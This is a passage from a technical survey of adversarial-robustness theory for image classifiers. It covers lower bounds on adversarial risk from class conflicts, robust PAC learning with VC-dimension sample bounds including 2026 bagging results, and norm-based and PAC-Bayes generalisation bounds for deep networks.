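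Matching 60 with 52 first would leave 45 and 65 without partners, and one pair proves a floor of only 1/10. In a two-class conflict graph, the largest matching gives the exact floor because, by the König–Egerváry theorem, it has as many pairs as the smallest set of examples whose removal ends all conflicts. Here, removing 52 and 60 is enough. A classifier can then assign each remaining example's label to every input within ε of it without contradiction.

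Bhagoji and colleagues compute the distance between every pair of images from different classes, mark those at most 2ε apart, and pass the marked pairs to a standard matching solver. They don't need to train a classifier or estimate a density.

### Floors for pairs of image classes

They applied this to classes 3 and 7 of three data sets: the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They used 2,000 training images per class and compared the floors with adversarially trained networks. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) repeated the $\ell_2$ calculations with 5,000 images per class. The table combines results from the two papers. A floor "leaves zero" at the budget where the first conflicts appear.

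| Data and norm | Floor leaves zero at about | Largest budget at which adversarial training worked |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_2$ | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, $\ell_2$ | below 4.6 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The minimum adversarial risk jumps to 50% at a budget of 0.5 because pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

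For $\ell_2$ budgets, training on MNIST still worked at some budgets where the floor was above zero, though the network's error was higher than the floor. On CIFAR-10, training failed to converge at budgets far below the one where conflicts begin. The floors therefore rank the two data sets in the wrong order of difficulty, because the CIFAR-10 classes are further apart but networks have more trouble with them. Part of the extra distance arises because CIFAR-10 images have more values. Spread evenly, a change of length 3.0 alters each MNIST pixel by 0.107, while a change of length 4.0 alters each CIFAR-10 value by 0.072.

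Networks may stay above the floors because training minimises cross-entropy rather than the error rate. Cross-entropy is a smooth loss that grows as the network assigns a lower probability to the correct class. To test this explanation, Bhagoji and colleagues computed the floor for cross-entropy. On Fashion-MNIST at an $\ell_2$ budget of 5.0, the floor was 0.401, while guessing gives 0.693. An 18-layer network reached 0.451 on its training images, and a 101-layer one reached about 0.42. Training the smaller network on the optimal classifier's probabilities, adjusted so that the correct class never got too little, lowered its loss to 0.419. On CIFAR-10 the gap was much larger. Because networks also stay above the floor for the loss they minimise, the use of cross-entropy can't be the whole explanation.

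### More than two classes

With three classes, images can conflict in pairs even when no single altered image is within reach of all three. Take one image from each class, each at $\ell_2$ distance $s$ from the other two. An attacker can turn any two of them into the same image once ε reaches $s/2$, but needs $s/\sqrt3\approx0.58s$ to do this to all three. Between these budgets, a classifier can choose at random, with equal probability, between the two classes an altered image could have come from. It is then right half the time on each image, and the minimum adversarial risk is 1/2. Once the attacker can make all three images identical, the minimum is 2/3. A classifier that doesn't randomise gets at most one of the three right in either case. With two classes, randomising never lowers the minimum risk.

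Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, handle any number of classes with a linear program. Let $p_v$ be the probability of example $v$, and let $q_v$ be the probability that the classifier is right about $v$ under the worst alteration. Then

$$1-\text{floor}=\max_{q\ge0}\sum_vp_vq_v\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{v\in e}q_v\le1\ \text{ for every } e,$$

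where $e$ is any set of examples from different classes that the attacker can merge into one input. The constraint holds because the probabilities a classifier assigns to different classes on that input cannot add up to more than 1.

The number of such sets grows quickly. For the CIFAR-10 training set at an $\ell_2$ budget of 4, the program took about three minutes with pairs only and nearly three hours with triples, and did not finish within a day with sets of four. Leaving out the larger sets can only lower the result, so it remains a valid lower bound. To see how much the omission could lower it, Dai and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the floor. The simplest version of their method puts the examples in random order and keeps each one that comes before every example it conflicts with. The kept examples don't conflict with each other, so some classifier gets them all right. The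 two bounds nearly coincide for budgets below about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, so at those budgets including larger sets could raise the pairs-only bound only slightly.

For the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7, the floors at different $\ell_2$ budgets are:

| Budget | All training images | 1,000 training images per digit | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.6% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
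| 3.0 | 11.0% | 8.8% | 7.7% |
| 3.5 | 25.9% | 22.8% | 21.8% |
| 4.0 | not computed | 40.8% | 39.9% |

Trained networks do much worse than the floors. On planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues found that the training method TRADES could not get the error much below 60% on its own training images, at a budget where the floor is close to zero. Larger networks helped only at the smallest budget tested. Removing the training images that even the optimal classifier cannot get fully right did not help. At a budget of 3, the error on the whole training set rose from 57% to 64%.

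When the paper was written, the best networks with certificates had a certified error on MNIST of 27% at a budget of 1.52 and 44% at 2.0. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 60% at 1.0 and 80% at 2.0. The minimum risk that class overlap forces at these budgets is zero or practically zero. Some of this gap may come from the certificates, since a network can be robust on an input without anyone being able to prove it.

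### How far apart the classes are

At the budgets that most experiments use, measuring the smallest distance between examples of different classes makes the matching unnecessary. If that distance is more than 2ε, there are no conflicts and the sample floor is zero. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured it in $\ell_\infty$ for four image data sets. One of them, Restricted ImageNet, contains larger photographs from a subset of ImageNet's classes.

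| Data set | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

At typical budgets, every distance between images of different classes exceeds 2ε. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, this holds only after removing a few bad examples, such as identical images with different labels. On CIFAR-10, no two training images of different classes conflict until ε reaches 0.106, more than three times the usual 8/255. Cats and horses alone did not conflict until about 0.2, which is consistent because searching all ten classes and 50,000 images finds closer pairs. Pydi and Jog report non-zero lower bounds on adversarial risk for some of these data sets, but Yang and colleagues note that the bounds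 are zero at typical budgets.

The separation also guarantees that a robust classifier exists for these points. As with localised data, assigning each input to the class whose region is nearest withstands any budget below half the distance between the classes. Yang and colleagues show that when classes are at least $2r$ apart, scores with Lipschitz constant $1/r$ and a margin of at least 2 are enough for this robustness.

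Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict on these data sets, and they support this with proof-of-concept networks that achieve both on some of them. This is a fair reply to claims that robustness must reduce accuracy on image data, but it concerns what a network can represent, and finding such a network from training data alone is a different problem. Applying the nearest-region rule requires knowing everywhere that each class can occur. With only a training set, the rule becomes nearest-neighbour classification, which misclassifies a test image that is far from every training image of another class but even further from those of its own.

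### Why a floor of zero proves little

All these floors describe a finite sample, and the floor of a sample is on average no higher than the floor of the distribution behind it. The reason is that the optimal classifier for a sample can depend on that sample:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\inf_f\hat R_\varepsilon(f)\Big]\ \le\ \inf_f\mathbb E\big[\hat R_\varepsilon(f)\big]=\inf_fR_\varepsilon(f).$$

The sample's floor can be as far as possible from the true floor. If labels are fair coin tosses independent of the inputs, the true floor is 50% at every budget. But if the inputs come from a continuous distribution, no two sampled inputs coincide, so at a small enough budget the sample has no conflicts and its floor is zero.

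High dimension makes this worse because sampled points are far apart even when their distributions overlap. In the earlier case of two Gaussian classes with 1,000 equal means, two examples from opposite classes are typically about 45 apart in $\ell_2$ distance. Among 5,000 examples per class, the closest pair is still about 40 apart, so the sample floor stays at zero until the budget reaches about 20. The true floor is already 50% at less than a sixth of that budget. Bhagoji and colleagues also found, in simulations with other Gaussian classes, that the gap between the two floors grows with dimension.

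Sample size has the same effect on image data, though a smaller one. For the three MNIST digits at a budget of 3.0, increasing the sample from 1,000 images per digit to about 6,000 raises the floor on adversarial risk from 8.8% to 11.0%. Two sample sizes are not enough to show where the increase would stop.

A sample floor well above zero is much better evidence. Replacing one of $N$ examples changes the sample floor by at most $1/N$, so McDiarmid's inequality applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true floor is no lower than the sample floor minus $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2N)}$. The three digits have about 18,800 training images, so the subtracted term is 1.1 percentage points at δ = 0.01. If those images are a random sample from some distribution, the true floor at a budget of 3.0 is therefore at least about 9.9%, and no network or training method can do better on that distribution.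 At the usual budgets, the sample floors are zero, so the inequality gives no information.

### What fills the gap on CIFAR-10

The standard test on CIFAR-10 uses an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks. The public leaderboard RobustBench collects the results. Carmon and colleagues' network, which had 62.5% robust accuracy under an earlier attack, was among the best in 2019. By 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues had reached about 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. *MeanSparse* (2024) raised this to about 75% by modifying an already trained network, which leaves an error rate of about 25%, still far above the sample floor of zero.

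At this budget, the main difficulty is generalising from the training images rather than fitting them, as in the 49-point gap that Yin and colleagues cite. Yang and colleagues also found large gaps between training and test accuracy for the three most robust methods they examined. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap for two of them. Dai and colleagues instead report networks that could not fit even their training images at larger $\ell_2$ budgets.

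More data or better training may not close a gap in generalisation, because a robust classifier can exist without being learnable. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this with inputs that consist of a corner of a high-dimensional cube and one extra coordinate. The sign of the extra coordinate always gives the label, so a learner quickly finds a linear classifier with perfect clean accuracy. An attacker can flip that sign if the coordinate is small. The corner also determines the label, and the attacker cannot change it, but the rule that links corners to labels can be any function. With 50 cube coordinates there are about $10^{15}$ corners, and a million examples reveal the labels of at most one in a billion. On the rest, a learner that cannot rely on the sign can only guess. The theorem shows that separated classes are no evidence that a robust classifier can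 be learned. It doesn't show that robust image classification is unlearnable, since natural images are surely more regular than an arbitrary function.

Some of the remaining errors may occur because the attack changed the image so that its original label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size and the amount and quality of training data, and found that the predicted accuracy levels off at about 90%. They then asked people to label the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy under the same attack would also be about 90%. The images that people misread no longer matched their original labels. The human study was small, so its estimate is rough, but if it is right, such images account for about 10 of the 25 percentage points of error.

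This also changes what a floor of zero means. The floor uses the corrupted-instance risk, so a classifier with zero risk would have to give the original label even to images in which people see something else. Those labels would be errors under the error-region definition.

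## Classes of finite VC dimension: how many examples robust learning needs

If the labels can follow any function, a robust classifier can exist and still be impossible to learn. Learning theory avoids this problem by fixing a class of classifiers in advance and requiring the learner to do about as well as the best one in the class.

Let $v$ be the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its classifiers can produce every pattern of answers. Without an attack, learning works for every data distribution exactly when $v$ is finite, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $v$. Two preprints from August and September 2026 prove that the same holds under attack if the learner may combine several classifiers from the class.

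### Robust PAC learning

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A learner robustly PAC learns a class $\mathcal F$ if, for every tolerance τ and failure probability δ, there is a sample size $n$ at which its output $\hat f$ satisfies

$$R_\varepsilon(\hat f)\ \le\ R^*+\tau,\qquad R^*=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}R_\varepsilon(f),$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the data distribution. The sample size may depend on the class, τ and δ, but not on the distribution. The benchmark $R^*$ is the best adversarial risk within the class, so it is never below the adversarial risk floor and can be far above it. The case $R^*=0$, in which some member of the class withstands every attack, is called realizable. The budget need not come from a norm, because the theorems below hold for any rule that specifies which alterations the attacker may make to each input.

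The theorems use the corrupted-instance risk. For the error-region risk, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* proves that no non-trivial class is robustly learnable for every distribution, even if the attacker can flip only one bit. For example, suppose all the probability lies on one input, and two labelling rules in the class agree on it but disagree on a neighbouring input. The training examples are identical under both rules, so the learner cannot know the neighbour's true label. Whatever label it predicts there, its error-region risk is 100% under one of the rules.

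### A class on which every proper learner fails

A proper learner must output a member of the class. The obvious one, robust fitting, picks the classifier with the lowest empirical adversarial risk, which is what adversarial training tries to do. Robust fitting works for half-spaces, whose VC dimension stays the same under attack. But Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class of VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner fails.

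A small version of their construction has three possible examples, at 0, 10 and 20, all labelled +1, and an attack budget of 1. The class has three classifiers, which output −1 only at 0.5, 10.5 and 20.5 respectively, and +1 everywhere else. No classifier outputs −1 at two points, so the VC dimension is 1. All three classify every unaltered example correctly, but an attacker can fool the first on the example at 0, the second on the one at 10 and the third on the one at 20.

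Suppose the distribution is uniform over two of the three examples, and the learner sees only the example at 0, which rules out the first classifier. The other two fit the sample equally well, but one has an adversarial risk of zero and the other has 50%. A proper learner can only guess between them, so its average adversarial risk is 25%.

A learner could solve this case with a few more examples, so the full construction grows with the sample size. For samples of size $n$, Montasser and colleagues use $3n$ possible examples and a class in which each classifier is vulnerable on exactly $n$ of them. The distribution is uniform over $2n$ of the examples. After seeing $n$ of these, a proper learner must still choose a classifier with $n$ vulnerable examples, and it cannot tell which unseen examples the distribution includes. Its average adversarial risk is at least 25%, although some classifier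 in the class has zero adversarial risk. No two classifiers output −1 at the same point, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. Merging the classes for all values of $n$ gives one class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn from any number of examples.

In the three-point version, the classifier that always outputs +1 is perfectly robust but isn't in the class. A majority vote of the three classifiers also always outputs +1, because at most one of them is wrong at any point. An improper learner can use this vote because it may output a classifier from outside the class.

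### The 2019 learner and the dual VC dimension

Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner succeeds on every class of finite VC dimension. In the realizable case, their learner works as follows:

1. It applies robust fitting to small subsets of the training sample, each with a number of examples proportional to $v$.
2. It uses boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to the altered inputs that the classifiers so far get wrong and adds a classifier that does well on them. It stops when well over half of the classifiers are right on every allowed alteration of every training example.
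3. It keeps a small number of these classifiers, chosen so that their majority vote is still right on all those alterations.

The number of classifiers in the last step depends on the dual VC dimension $v^*$, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every possible combination of +1 and −1 answers occurs on some input. About $v^*$ classifiers are enough to preserve the vote on all inputs at once.

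The final classifier therefore depends on only $k$ training examples, where $k$ is of order $vv^*$. For any fixed choice of these $k$ examples, the other $n-k$ serve as a fresh test set. Allowing for all $n^k$ possible choices, the adversarial risk is at most

$$\frac{k\ln n+\ln(1/\delta)}{n-k}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs $vv^*/\tau$ examples.

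For half-spaces, $v^*$ is about as large as $v$, but for some classes it is $2^{v+1}-1$. With $v=10$, $v^*$ can therefore be 2,047, which makes the product $vv^*$ 20,470. The learner is also impractically slow, since it applies robust fitting about $n^v$ times, or about $10^{30}$ times with 1,000 examples and $v=10$. Montasser and colleagues left open whether the exponential dependence on $v$ was necessary.

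### The 2026 bounds

It isn't. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved that in the realizable case a number of examples of order

$$\frac{v+\ln(1/\delta)}{\tau}$$

is enough. The dual VC dimension no longer appears. Up to a constant factor, no learner can do better for all attackers, because one possible attacker is unable to change anything, and ordinary learning already requires this many examples.

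When $R^*$ is above zero, Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that their learner satisfies

$$R_\varepsilon(\hat f)\ \le\ R^*+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(v+\ln(1/\delta))}{n}}+\frac{v+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

for a universal constant $C$. This also matches the best possible rate without an attack. If $v=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, the excess over $R^*$ is about 0.1 percentage points when $R^*=0$ and about 1.1 points when $R^*=10\%$, ignoring constants and the terms in δ. Montasser's bound for this case has additional logarithmic factors.

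Both papers use bagging, which Breiman introduced in 1996. It trains a classifier on each of many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. The papers are recent, and all three authors report using AI systems to develop their ideas and proofs. Hanneke and Shaeiri's central argument for the realizable case is short enough to check by hand.

### Binomial bagging and its counting proof

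Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner applies robust fitting to each of the $2^n$ subsets of the training sample and takes a majority vote of the results. This is equivalent to keeping each example independently with probability 1/2 and averaging over all outcomes. They call the method binomial bagging because the number of examples kept has a binomial distribution.

The proof counts leave-one-out errors. It starts with any $n$ examples that some member of the class classifies correctly under every allowed alteration. An example is hard if the vote trained on the other $n-1$ examples is wrong on some allowed alteration of it. For each of the $q$ hard examples, the proof fixes one allowed alteration on which that vote is wrong. It then shows that $q$ is at most $60v$, however large $n$ is.

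1. **Errors are common.** Half of the $2^n$ subsets omit a given hard example. The vote of their classifiers is wrong on its fixed alteration, so at least half of them are wrong there. That is at least a quarter of all subsets. Averaged over all subsets, a classifier is therefore wrong on at least $q/4$ of the $q$ fixed alterations.

2. **Many subsets produce many errors.** Let $g$ be the share of subsets whose classifier is wrong on at least $q/5$ of the fixed alterations. The average number of errors is at most $gq+(1-g)q/5$. Since the average is at least $q/4$, the share $g$ is at least 1/16.

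3. **Many of these subsets produce the same errors.** By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension $v$ can produce at most $M=\sum_{j\le v}\binom qj$ patterns of right and wrong answers on $q$ inputs. At least $2^n/16$ subsets produce a pattern with $q/5$ or more errors, so at least $2^n/(16M)$ of them must share one such pattern.

4. **Subsets with the same errors omit the same examples.** If a subset contains a hard example, robust fitting makes its classifier right on every allowed alteration of that example, including the fixed one. Every subset that produces the shared pattern must therefore omit all the examples on which the pattern has an error. There are at least $q/5$ of these, so at most $2^{n-q/5}$ subsets can produce it.

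Comparing the last two counts gives

$$2^{q/5}\ \le\ 16M .$$

The left side grows exponentially in $q$, while $M$ grows only like $q^v$, so the inequality fails once $q$ is large enough. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that it always fails when $q > 60v$. For $v=1$, we have $M = q+1$, and direct calculation shows that at most 48 examples can be hard.

This count also bounds the adversarial risk on new inputs. In a random sample, the omitted example has the same distribution as a new one, so a vote trained on $n-1$ examples has average adversarial risk at most $60v/n$. To get a bound that holds with high probability, the learner repeats the procedure on the first $t$ examples for each $t$ from about $n/4$ to $n-1$, and takes a majority of the resulting votes.

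The fourth step relies on a perfect robust fit, which is not always possible when $R^*$ is above zero. In that case, Hanneke and Shaeiri replace the simple majority with the share of classifiers that vote for each answer. They average these shares over a range of sample sizes, then use held-out examples to choose the share at which the answer switches.

A single classifier from robust fitting has no such guarantee, because an attacker needs only one alteration of each example that fools it. That alteration can differ between classifiers, but to fool the vote, the same alteration has to fool at least half of them. Montasser also relies on this difference in his proof. He uses ordinary bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement, and shows that for most inputs no allowed alteration fools more than a small share of the classifiers.

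### How many training runs

The exact vote over $2^n$ subsets is impossible to compute for any realistic sample, but a random selection of subsets approximates it. In the realizable case, Montasser's learner needs a number of robust fits of order $v^*+\ln(1/\delta)$, so the dual VC dimension $v^*$ affects the number of fits instead of the number of examples. The fits do not depend on each other, so they can run in parallel, whereas each round of boosting depends on the earlier ones.

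Montasser also proves that some classes require this many runs. For every $v$, he constructs classes with $v^*=2^{v+1}-1$ on which any learner that calls a robust-fitting routine fewer than $v^*$ times can fail, no matter how many examples it has. Failure here means that its adversarial risk exceeds 20% with probability at least 1/3. For any $v^*-1$ classifiers from such a class, there are two inputs with opposite correct labels that each classifier labels the same, so no combination of the classifiers can tell the two inputs apart.

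When there is no attack, a majority vote of three ordinary fits is optimal. In the worst case, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant, but it can need exponentially more training runs.

### Tolerant learning

Before 2026, researchers had tried to reduce the number of examples needed by relaxing the benchmark. In tolerant learning, which Hanneke and Shaeiri credit to Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), the attacker has budget ε, but the learner only has to match the best adversarial risk in the class at the larger budget $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$. For example, on images with a budget of 8/255 and γ = 0.25, the benchmark is the best risk at 10/255.

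According to Montasser, the best earlier bound for this problem was of order

$$\frac{v\,\big(\ln v+d\ln(1+1/\gamma)\big)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\tau},$$

up to further logarithmic factors. For images with 3,072 values and γ = 0.25, the term with $d$ makes this several thousand times larger than $v/\tau$. The new bound in the realizable case is of order $v/\tau$ with no tolerance at all, so tolerance no longer reduces the number of examples in the worst case.

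Tolerance can still make the learner simpler. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite tolerant learners that are "almost proper", and a version of robust fitting that works for bounded alterations under extra geometric conditions. But even with tolerance, proper learning remains impossible for some classes of VC dimension 1.

### Why Gaussian classes can still need more examples

The Gaussian classes of Schmidt and colleagues require many more examples under attack, which is consistent with the 2026 theorems because the two results concern different comparisons. Schmidt and colleagues keep the distribution fixed and compare learning with and without an attack. The 2026 theorems show that the hardest distribution for robust learning requires the same number of examples, up to a constant, as the hardest distribution for ordinary learning.

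The number of examples needed for a particular distribution can be far below both. In the earlier example with a million features, one example was enough for a low clean risk and 25 for a low adversarial risk. Linear classifiers without a constant term have a VC dimension equal to the number of features, so $v/\tau$ at a tolerance of 1% is 100 million. The rise from one example to 25 is consistent with a worst-case requirement of that size.

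The number of examples a learner needs also depends on the risk it has to approach. An ordinary learner has to approach the best clean risk in the class, while a robust learner has to approach $R^*$, which may be much higher. For example, when the attacker can make two Gaussian classes identical, $R^*$ is 50%, and a learner can achieve this without any data by always giving the same answer.

Some attackers reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Montasser and colleagues consider the class of all possible classifiers on an infinite set of inputs, which has infinite VC dimension, and an attacker who can turn any input into any other. The best classifier against this attacker gives every input the same label, so one example is enough in the realizable case. Finite VC dimension is therefore sufficient for robust learning but not necessary, and the number of examples needed for a given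 class and attacker may be much smaller than the 2026 bounds.

### From the theorem to trained networks

The theorems assume a routine that finds the classifier with the lowest empirical adversarial risk in the class. For deep networks, adversarial training only approximates this. If a network trained on a subset still misclassifies some alteration of an example in that subset, the fourth counting step of the proof fails.

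The VC dimension of networks is a larger problem. A network architecture that can fit every two-class labelling of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so $v/n$ is at least 1 and the bound is vacuous even with a constant of 1. Hanneke and Shaeiri chose a simple argument over a small constant, and with the constant of 60 from the counting proof, the bound on average risk is vacuous for much simpler classes too. For example, half-spaces on 784 pixels have a VC dimension of 785, so $60v/n$ stays above 1 until there are 47,100 examples.

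It's also unclear whether proper learning is what limits real networks. The class on which every proper learner fails is artificial, and Montasser and colleagues left open whether any commonly used network architecture behaves like it. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether voting among adversarially trained networks could narrow the robust generalisation gap or reduce robust overfitting, in which longer adversarial training makes a network less robust on new inputs. The theorem is a reason to try this but not evidence that it would work, because its guarantee is vacuous for such networks. Each additional vote also requires another compute-intensive training run.

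Finally, the theorem does not ensure that $R^*$ is low. If the best classifier in the class errs on 40% of inputs under attack, a learner with 41% error has succeeded by this definition. A designer can try to lower $R^*$ by choosing a richer class, but this usually raises $v$ and therefore the number of examples required.

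## Deep networks: bounds from weight norms, and how well they track measured robustness

Since the VC dimension gives only vacuous bounds for deep networks, norm-based bounds use the size of the weights relative to the margins instead, as for linear classifiers. A network with $L$ layers and no constant terms computes

$$f(x)=W_L\,\varphi\big(W_{L-1}\cdots\varphi(W_1x)\big),$$

where each $W_i$ is a matrix of weights and φ is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output has one score per class, and the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score.

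The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The stable rank, $\|W\|_F^2/\|W\|_2^2$, is low when $W$ stretches only a few directions strongly. The numerical examples below use a network with ten layers of width 512, each with spectral norm 2 and stable rank 50, trained on 50,000 examples of $\ell_2$ norm at most 30.

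### Why the worst alteration has no formula

For a linear classifier, the slope of the score is the same everywhere, so it gives the worst alteration directly. But a network's slope varies with the input, and following the slope at the starting point can miss a successful attack. For example, a network with one input and two hidden units can have the score $\max(0,x)-3\max(0,x-1)$, where a positive score means class +1. This score rises until $x=1$ and then falls. Suppose an attacker starts at $x=0.9$, which has label +1, with a budget of 0.8. The slope there is positive, so following it to lower the score means moving left to $x=0.1$, where the score is still positive at 0.1. Moving right by the same amount succeeds, because the score at $x=1.7$ is −0.4.

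Each hidden unit can add such a bend, so the loss of a large network can have many local maxima within the budget. Khim and Loh cite the observation that the loss is often not concave in the alteration, so gradient-based attacks may miss the maximum. Theorists also have no expression for the maximum to substitute into the definition of Rademacher complexity.

One way round this is to analyse a stronger attacker whose worst case is easier to calculate. A bound on the damage this attacker can do also holds for the real one, but it may be much looser.

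### Stronger attackers that are easier to analyse

Khim and Loh call their function transformation for networks the tree transform. A path runs from one unit in the first hidden layer through one unit in each later layer to the output, so a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each has 10,000 paths. The tree transform allows a separate alteration for each path, although a real attacker must use the same altered input for all of them. Because φ is increasing, the best alteration for a single path has the same form as for a linear classifier. It shifts the total entering the path's first unit by ε times the dual norm of that unit's weights, in a direction that depends on the signs of the later weights.

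For two classes and inputs of norm at most $B$, this gives a Rademacher complexity of at most

$$(aB+b\varepsilon)\;\prod_{i=2}^{L}\|W_i\|_\infty\;\cdot\;\frac{\sqrt{2(L-1)\ln2}+1}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $a$ limits the Frobenius norm of the first layer, $b$ limits the dual norm of each of its rows, and $\|W_i\|_\infty$ is the largest $\ell_1$ norm of any row of $W_i$. Each norm is taken at its largest value in the class. As in the linear case, the attack adds a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, but the product can be very large. If the example network's weights are normally distributed, a typical row has an $\ell_1$ norm of about 11, so each later layer multiplies the bound by at least that much, even though its spectral norm is only 2.

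Yin and colleagues instead use a convex surrogate for the adversarial loss of networks with one hidden layer under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Each ReLU has slope 0 or 1, so an attack can change the score by at most ε times the largest $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient over all patterns of slopes. Searching every pattern is infeasible, so they replace the search with a semidefinite programme, a convex problem whose optimal value is never smaller than the true maximum. Khim and Loh trace the method to Raghunathan and colleagues, who had used it to certify robustness. The resulting bound is useful only if the surrogate loss is small on the training data, which is a stronger requirement than a small adversarial loss.

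The reduction by Tu, Zhang and Tao (2019), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, applies to any number of layers and classes. They define a transport map that sends each example $(x,y)$ to $(x^*,y)$, where $x^*$ is the worst alteration of $x$. The adversarial risk on the original distribution $P$ is then the ordinary risk on the transported distribution. That distribution depends on the classifier, so ordinary learning theory doesn't apply to it directly. But it always lies within Wasserstein distance ε of $P$, because no input moves further than ε. (The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into another.) Therefore

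$$R_\varepsilon(f)\ \le\ \sup_{Q:\ \mathrm{W}(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}R_Q(f).$$

The right-hand side covers attacks that no real attacker could make. The distance limits only the average movement, so $Q$ may move 1% of the inputs by 100ε and leave the rest unchanged. Tu and colleagues also count a changed label as a move of length 1. At a budget of 1, $Q$ can therefore change labels so that the classifier is wrong on every example, which makes the right-hand side equal 1 for every classifier. For inputs of norm 30, that budget is about 3% of the input's length. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose because it considers the worst distribution in the ball.

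To bound the generalisation term, they use covering numbers. A covering number is the smallest number of functions needed for every function in the class to be within a given distance of one of them. For ReLU networks, the main part of the result is

$$\frac{288}{\gamma\sqrt n}\;B\,h\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|_2\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sqrt{\frac{\|W_i\|_F}{\|W_i\|_2}}\,\right)^{2},$$

where $h$ is the largest width, including the number of input features. With 512 features and a margin γ of 1, this is about 14 billion for the example network. The attack hardly affects this number, since it adds separate terms. One of these, an extra complexity term, is at most proportional to 1/ε and so becomes small for large budgets. Tu and colleagues explain that many classifiers perform equally badly against a strong attacker, which makes the class effectively simpler. In the bounds of Khim and Loh and of Yin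 and colleagues, the corresponding term grows in proportion to ε.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average risk of a classifier with random weights. Before seeing any data, the learner fixes a distribution $P$ over weights, called the prior. After training, the learner chooses another distribution $Q$ and draws the weights from it. The bound is the average risk on the sample plus a penalty that grows with the difference between $Q$ and $P$. If $Q$ consists of the trained weights $w$ plus random noise $u$, the version that Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, use is

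$$\mathbb E_u\big[R(f_{w+u})\big]\ \le\ \mathbb E_u\big[\hat R(f_{w+u})\big]+2\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2n/\delta)\big)}{n-1}},$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the average, over weights drawn from $Q$, of the logarithm of the ratio between their densities under $Q$ and $P$. If both distributions are normal with standard deviation σ for every weight, and the prior is centred at zero, the divergence is simply $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$.

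More noise therefore gives a smaller penalty. The squared weights of the example network sum to 2,000, so with σ = 1 and δ = 0.01 the penalty is 0.40. But the typical weight in a 512 by 512 layer is only about 0.03, so noise of size 1 would be about 30 times as large as the weight itself.

The guarantee extends to the network without noise if the noise is small enough that, with probability at least ½, it changes the difference between any two scores by less than γ/2 on every input. A training example whose margin exceeds γ then keeps a margin above γ/2, and a new input that the original network misclassifies has a margin of at most γ/2 once the noise is added. The risk of the original network is therefore at most the risk of the noisy ones, measured at margin γ/2.

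To find how much noise this permits, let $U_i$ be the noise in layer $i$. By the time it reaches the output, the other layers may have stretched it by the product of their spectral norms. If $\|U_i\|_2$ is at most $\|W_i\|_2/L$ in every layer, the change in the difference between two scores is at most

$$2eB\prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W_l\|_2\;\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2}.$$

For the example network with γ = 1, the proof sets σ to about two billionths, roughly one ten-millionth the size of a typical weight. The penalty contains $1/\sigma$, so a smaller σ makes it larger.

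### What the attack changes

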